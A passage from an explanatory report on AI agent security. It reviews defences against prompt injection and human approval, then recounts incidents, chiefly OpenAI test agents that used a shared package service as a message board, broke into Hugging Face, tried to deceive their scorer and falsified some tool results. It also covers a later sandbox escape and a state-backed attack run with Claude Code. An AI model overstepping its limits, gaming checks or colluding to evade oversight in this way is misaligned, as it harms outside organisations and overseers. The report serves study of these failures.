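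Kaer's advantage in completed tasks is unsurprising on a benchmark designed to require replanning, but it supports the general idea. Kaer's main limitation for open-ended research is that it replans only after a failure. If a browsing agent completes its search and discovers a better line of inquiry, nothing prompts a new plan. The agent could report a failure to trigger replanning, but it would have to choose from a fixed list of reasons and couldn't describe what it had discovered.

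#### Judges that see less

Xiang and colleagues accept that some decisions need a language model, such as whether a change of plan still serves the user. They propose showing that model only a structured summary of the change and asking it one narrow question. Several existing systems instead let a model read raw web text while it decides on permissions, so an attacker can write text aimed at that model. It should also be easier to train a model to answer a narrow question reliably.

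*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its own design, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. If that result holds for tasks that need frequent replanning, the trade-off between security and task completion may be less severe than CaMeL's results suggest.

### Human approval

A developer can also have a person approve or reject each risky action. The agents keep most of their flexibility, because the person can approve something that nobody planned, but the defence works only if the person notices what is wrong.

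Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that people will review an agent's actions reliably. Tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Most people can't judge a shell command, and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocuous. Even a careful reader can miss stolen data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Reviewing an email before the assistant sends it takes little effort on a desktop but is much harder through a voice interface.

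How often people accept requests is a poor measure of how well they review them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them accepts 100%. To distinguish the two, a study would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people reject.

Asking for approval less often should help. With a design such as CaMeL, a person could approve the whole program once before it runs, instead of approving dozens of separate commands. But in experiments by Foerster and colleagues, the programs averaged 52 lines of code on AgentDojo and 213 lines for desktop tasks, so the person would have to be a programmer willing to read that much code.

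Some requests are hard to judge, even for an expert who reads them. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds online instructions to install a package that looks relevant to the task but contains malware. People often follow such instructions without checking them, so a user asked to approve the installation may well approve it.

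## Incidents on real systems

Human approval and the other defences work only where a developer has turned them on. In most recorded incidents, the agents were in security tests or training runs, and developers had often turned off some safeguards to measure what the model could do. Several of these agents, which could run code, reached the internet and then entered computers belonging to other organisations.

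### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag, which proves that the agent succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal service that many sandboxes shared.

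Some of the agents used that service as a message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

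The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent obtained confidential files from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part.

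Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the outside investigation, lists the systems involved:

| System | Access | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
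| Hugging Face | 41 production workers (programs that process datasets), administrator-level access to a computing cluster, and production credentials | The agents downloaded private data and four private code repositories |
| A customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal | Full control inside the customer's container | The agents used it as a relay; Modal says its own platform was not compromised |
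| A user's account at an unnamed company | Storage, through credentials already exposed online | The agents kept stolen credentials and attack tools there |
| OpenAI's research infrastructure | Administrator access to the package service and, on 19 July, to a computing cluster | The agents may have exposed some internal systems to the internet |

The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never became part of the product. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

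Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. It found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents' administrator-level access went far beyond this and could have let them alter or delete material unrelated to their tasks. One agent held back from restarting or deleting servers because of the risk.

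### Why they attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a model to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Much of what they did afterwards was meant to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

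Accounts of the agents' motive differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were looking for benchmark material and reference answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. A model also labeled each agent with one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

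These figures fit both accounts, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. The investigators say they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Nobody has reported evidence that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. An employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive said there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

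### What the message board added

These agents developed much of the structure of a team, although no developer had set them up as one or given them an orchestrator. An agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left. The second agent became a coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

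The board gave the agents several things that an isolated agent lacks:

- **Memory.** Findings stayed available after the agent that made them had stopped.
- **Reuse.** Once one agent had found credentials or a flaw, hundreds of others could use the discovery without repeating the search.
- **Experiments at another agent's expense.** Some agents agreed to tests that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result.
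- **Information about scoring.** A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so it can't see what happens next. Some agents arranged for a message to reach the board after they had submitted.

One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to give up its chance of success for such a test. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. At least some agents had learned in training to cooperate, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

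Coordination among the agents often failed. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. False alarms and duplicated work were also common.

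Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is most convincing for the information about scoring, which an agent could hardly have collected after its own run had ended. It is less certain for the break-in, because individual agents found the credentials, obtained the first files and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to an instance of its research model.

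Settling the question would require comparing these results with those of the same agents attempting the same tasks with no means of communicating, and nobody has published such a comparison. The board clearly increased the number of agents involved and probably made the attack faster and broader. The attack went from the first commands on one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

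### Agents that objected

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the work was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

One exception was an agent that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another agent found email credentials and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner to request access. A third agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the second complied. The board had no way to enforce the veto, so it depended on the second agent choosing to ask and to accept the answer.

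No agent is known to have alerted a person. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others reasoned that they had no one to report to. A developer could remove the second reason by giving every agent a simple way to contact a human.

### Warnings before the breach

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had begun leaving messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

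| Date | Sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action at this point |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic made the package service unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
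| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in the research environment | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels in some cases, which probably made the model more likely to use them again even after the board was deleted.

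Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when some of the credentials OpenAI had found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Outside investigators later concluded that OpenAI's agents had used two compromised Hugging Face accounts to send the company malformed files weeks before the breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). In its own report, OpenAI says that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, but that it has no evidence connecting that activity to the July attack.

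### How far the two reports can be trusted

OpenAI and the outside investigators both found that the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, and neither found much evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators received.

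The outside investigation was partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the period they examined, could remove non-public information from the published report, and agreed to a list of seven questions that did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

The volume of data also forced the investigators to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They corrected several of its mistakes and expect others remain. They noticed no case of Sol deliberately misleading them but could not rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of motive because they depend less on Sol's judgement.

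METR has argued that a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### OpenAI's changes, and another escape

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training models derived from it. It now requires untrusted code in its research environment to run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions around each machine and around the whole cluster. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security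 team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also tested some of the safeguards that its products already use. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and harness from its coding product Codex could cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI examined. These are the company's own results, and they apply to its products, whereas the agents in July ran without either safeguard.

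A later case raises doubts about how quickly the new monitoring can stop a run. On 20 September, an agent in a training run left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a lawsuit by the state of California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. OpenAI is developing tools to end such runs automatically when staff don't respond.

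This escape involved a single agent, so it didn't depend on coordination. In response, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The earlier warnings support California's case that OpenAI could have expected another escape, but they don't show that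 anyone could have predicted an attack on this scale.

California alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It is seeking a court order changing OpenAI's practices and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to software databases and to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these allegations.

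OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would continue to work with the Attorney General's office on safety standards (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Before the suit, several large developers had signed a nonbinding White House agreement on responsible development.

The complaint also shows that public reporting can be incomplete. California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been brief and harmless, but outsiders can't judge that from a total.

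### Incidents at other developers

NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

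Anthropic traced its breaches to faults in how the tests were set up, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions that were in place. A misconfiguration is easier to correct, but it can turn an ordinary test into an attack even if the agent doesn't intend to leave the test. An agent told to break into a simulated company may have little reason to doubt that a real company's server is part of the exercise. Meta's case and a similar one involving Google arose in tests by the security firm Irregular.

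These disclosures don't include the number of comparable tests that ended without an incident, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The UK AI Security Institute did report enough to calculate one. In 122 runs with safeguards off, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. The rate would probably be lower for a product with its safeguards on, and it could be higher for tasks that an agent can't complete legitimately.

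Developers also decide what to look for and what to publish. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a company that discloses more incidents doesn't necessarily have more dangerous agents.

### An espionage campaign with human operators

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Their software split each attack into small tasks for several Claude agents, which made each step look less suspicious.

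Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It also said that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would normally let other defenders recognise the same attackers. They also questioned how Anthropic had measured the agents' share of the work, since the attack relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. The report is reasonable evidence that attackers used a team of agents, but Anthropic is the only source for the 80–90% figure.

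### What developers disclose about deployed agents

Most of these incidents happened in laboratories, so they provide little evidence of how often agents in everyday products misbehave. Public documentation doesn't provide this information either. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by university researchers, examined 30 deployed agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

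If the developer of one of these agents hasn't documented its tests or sandbox, a customer who wants to add the agent to a team may have to test it to find out what its code can reach. The developer may still have run the tests and included a sandbox.
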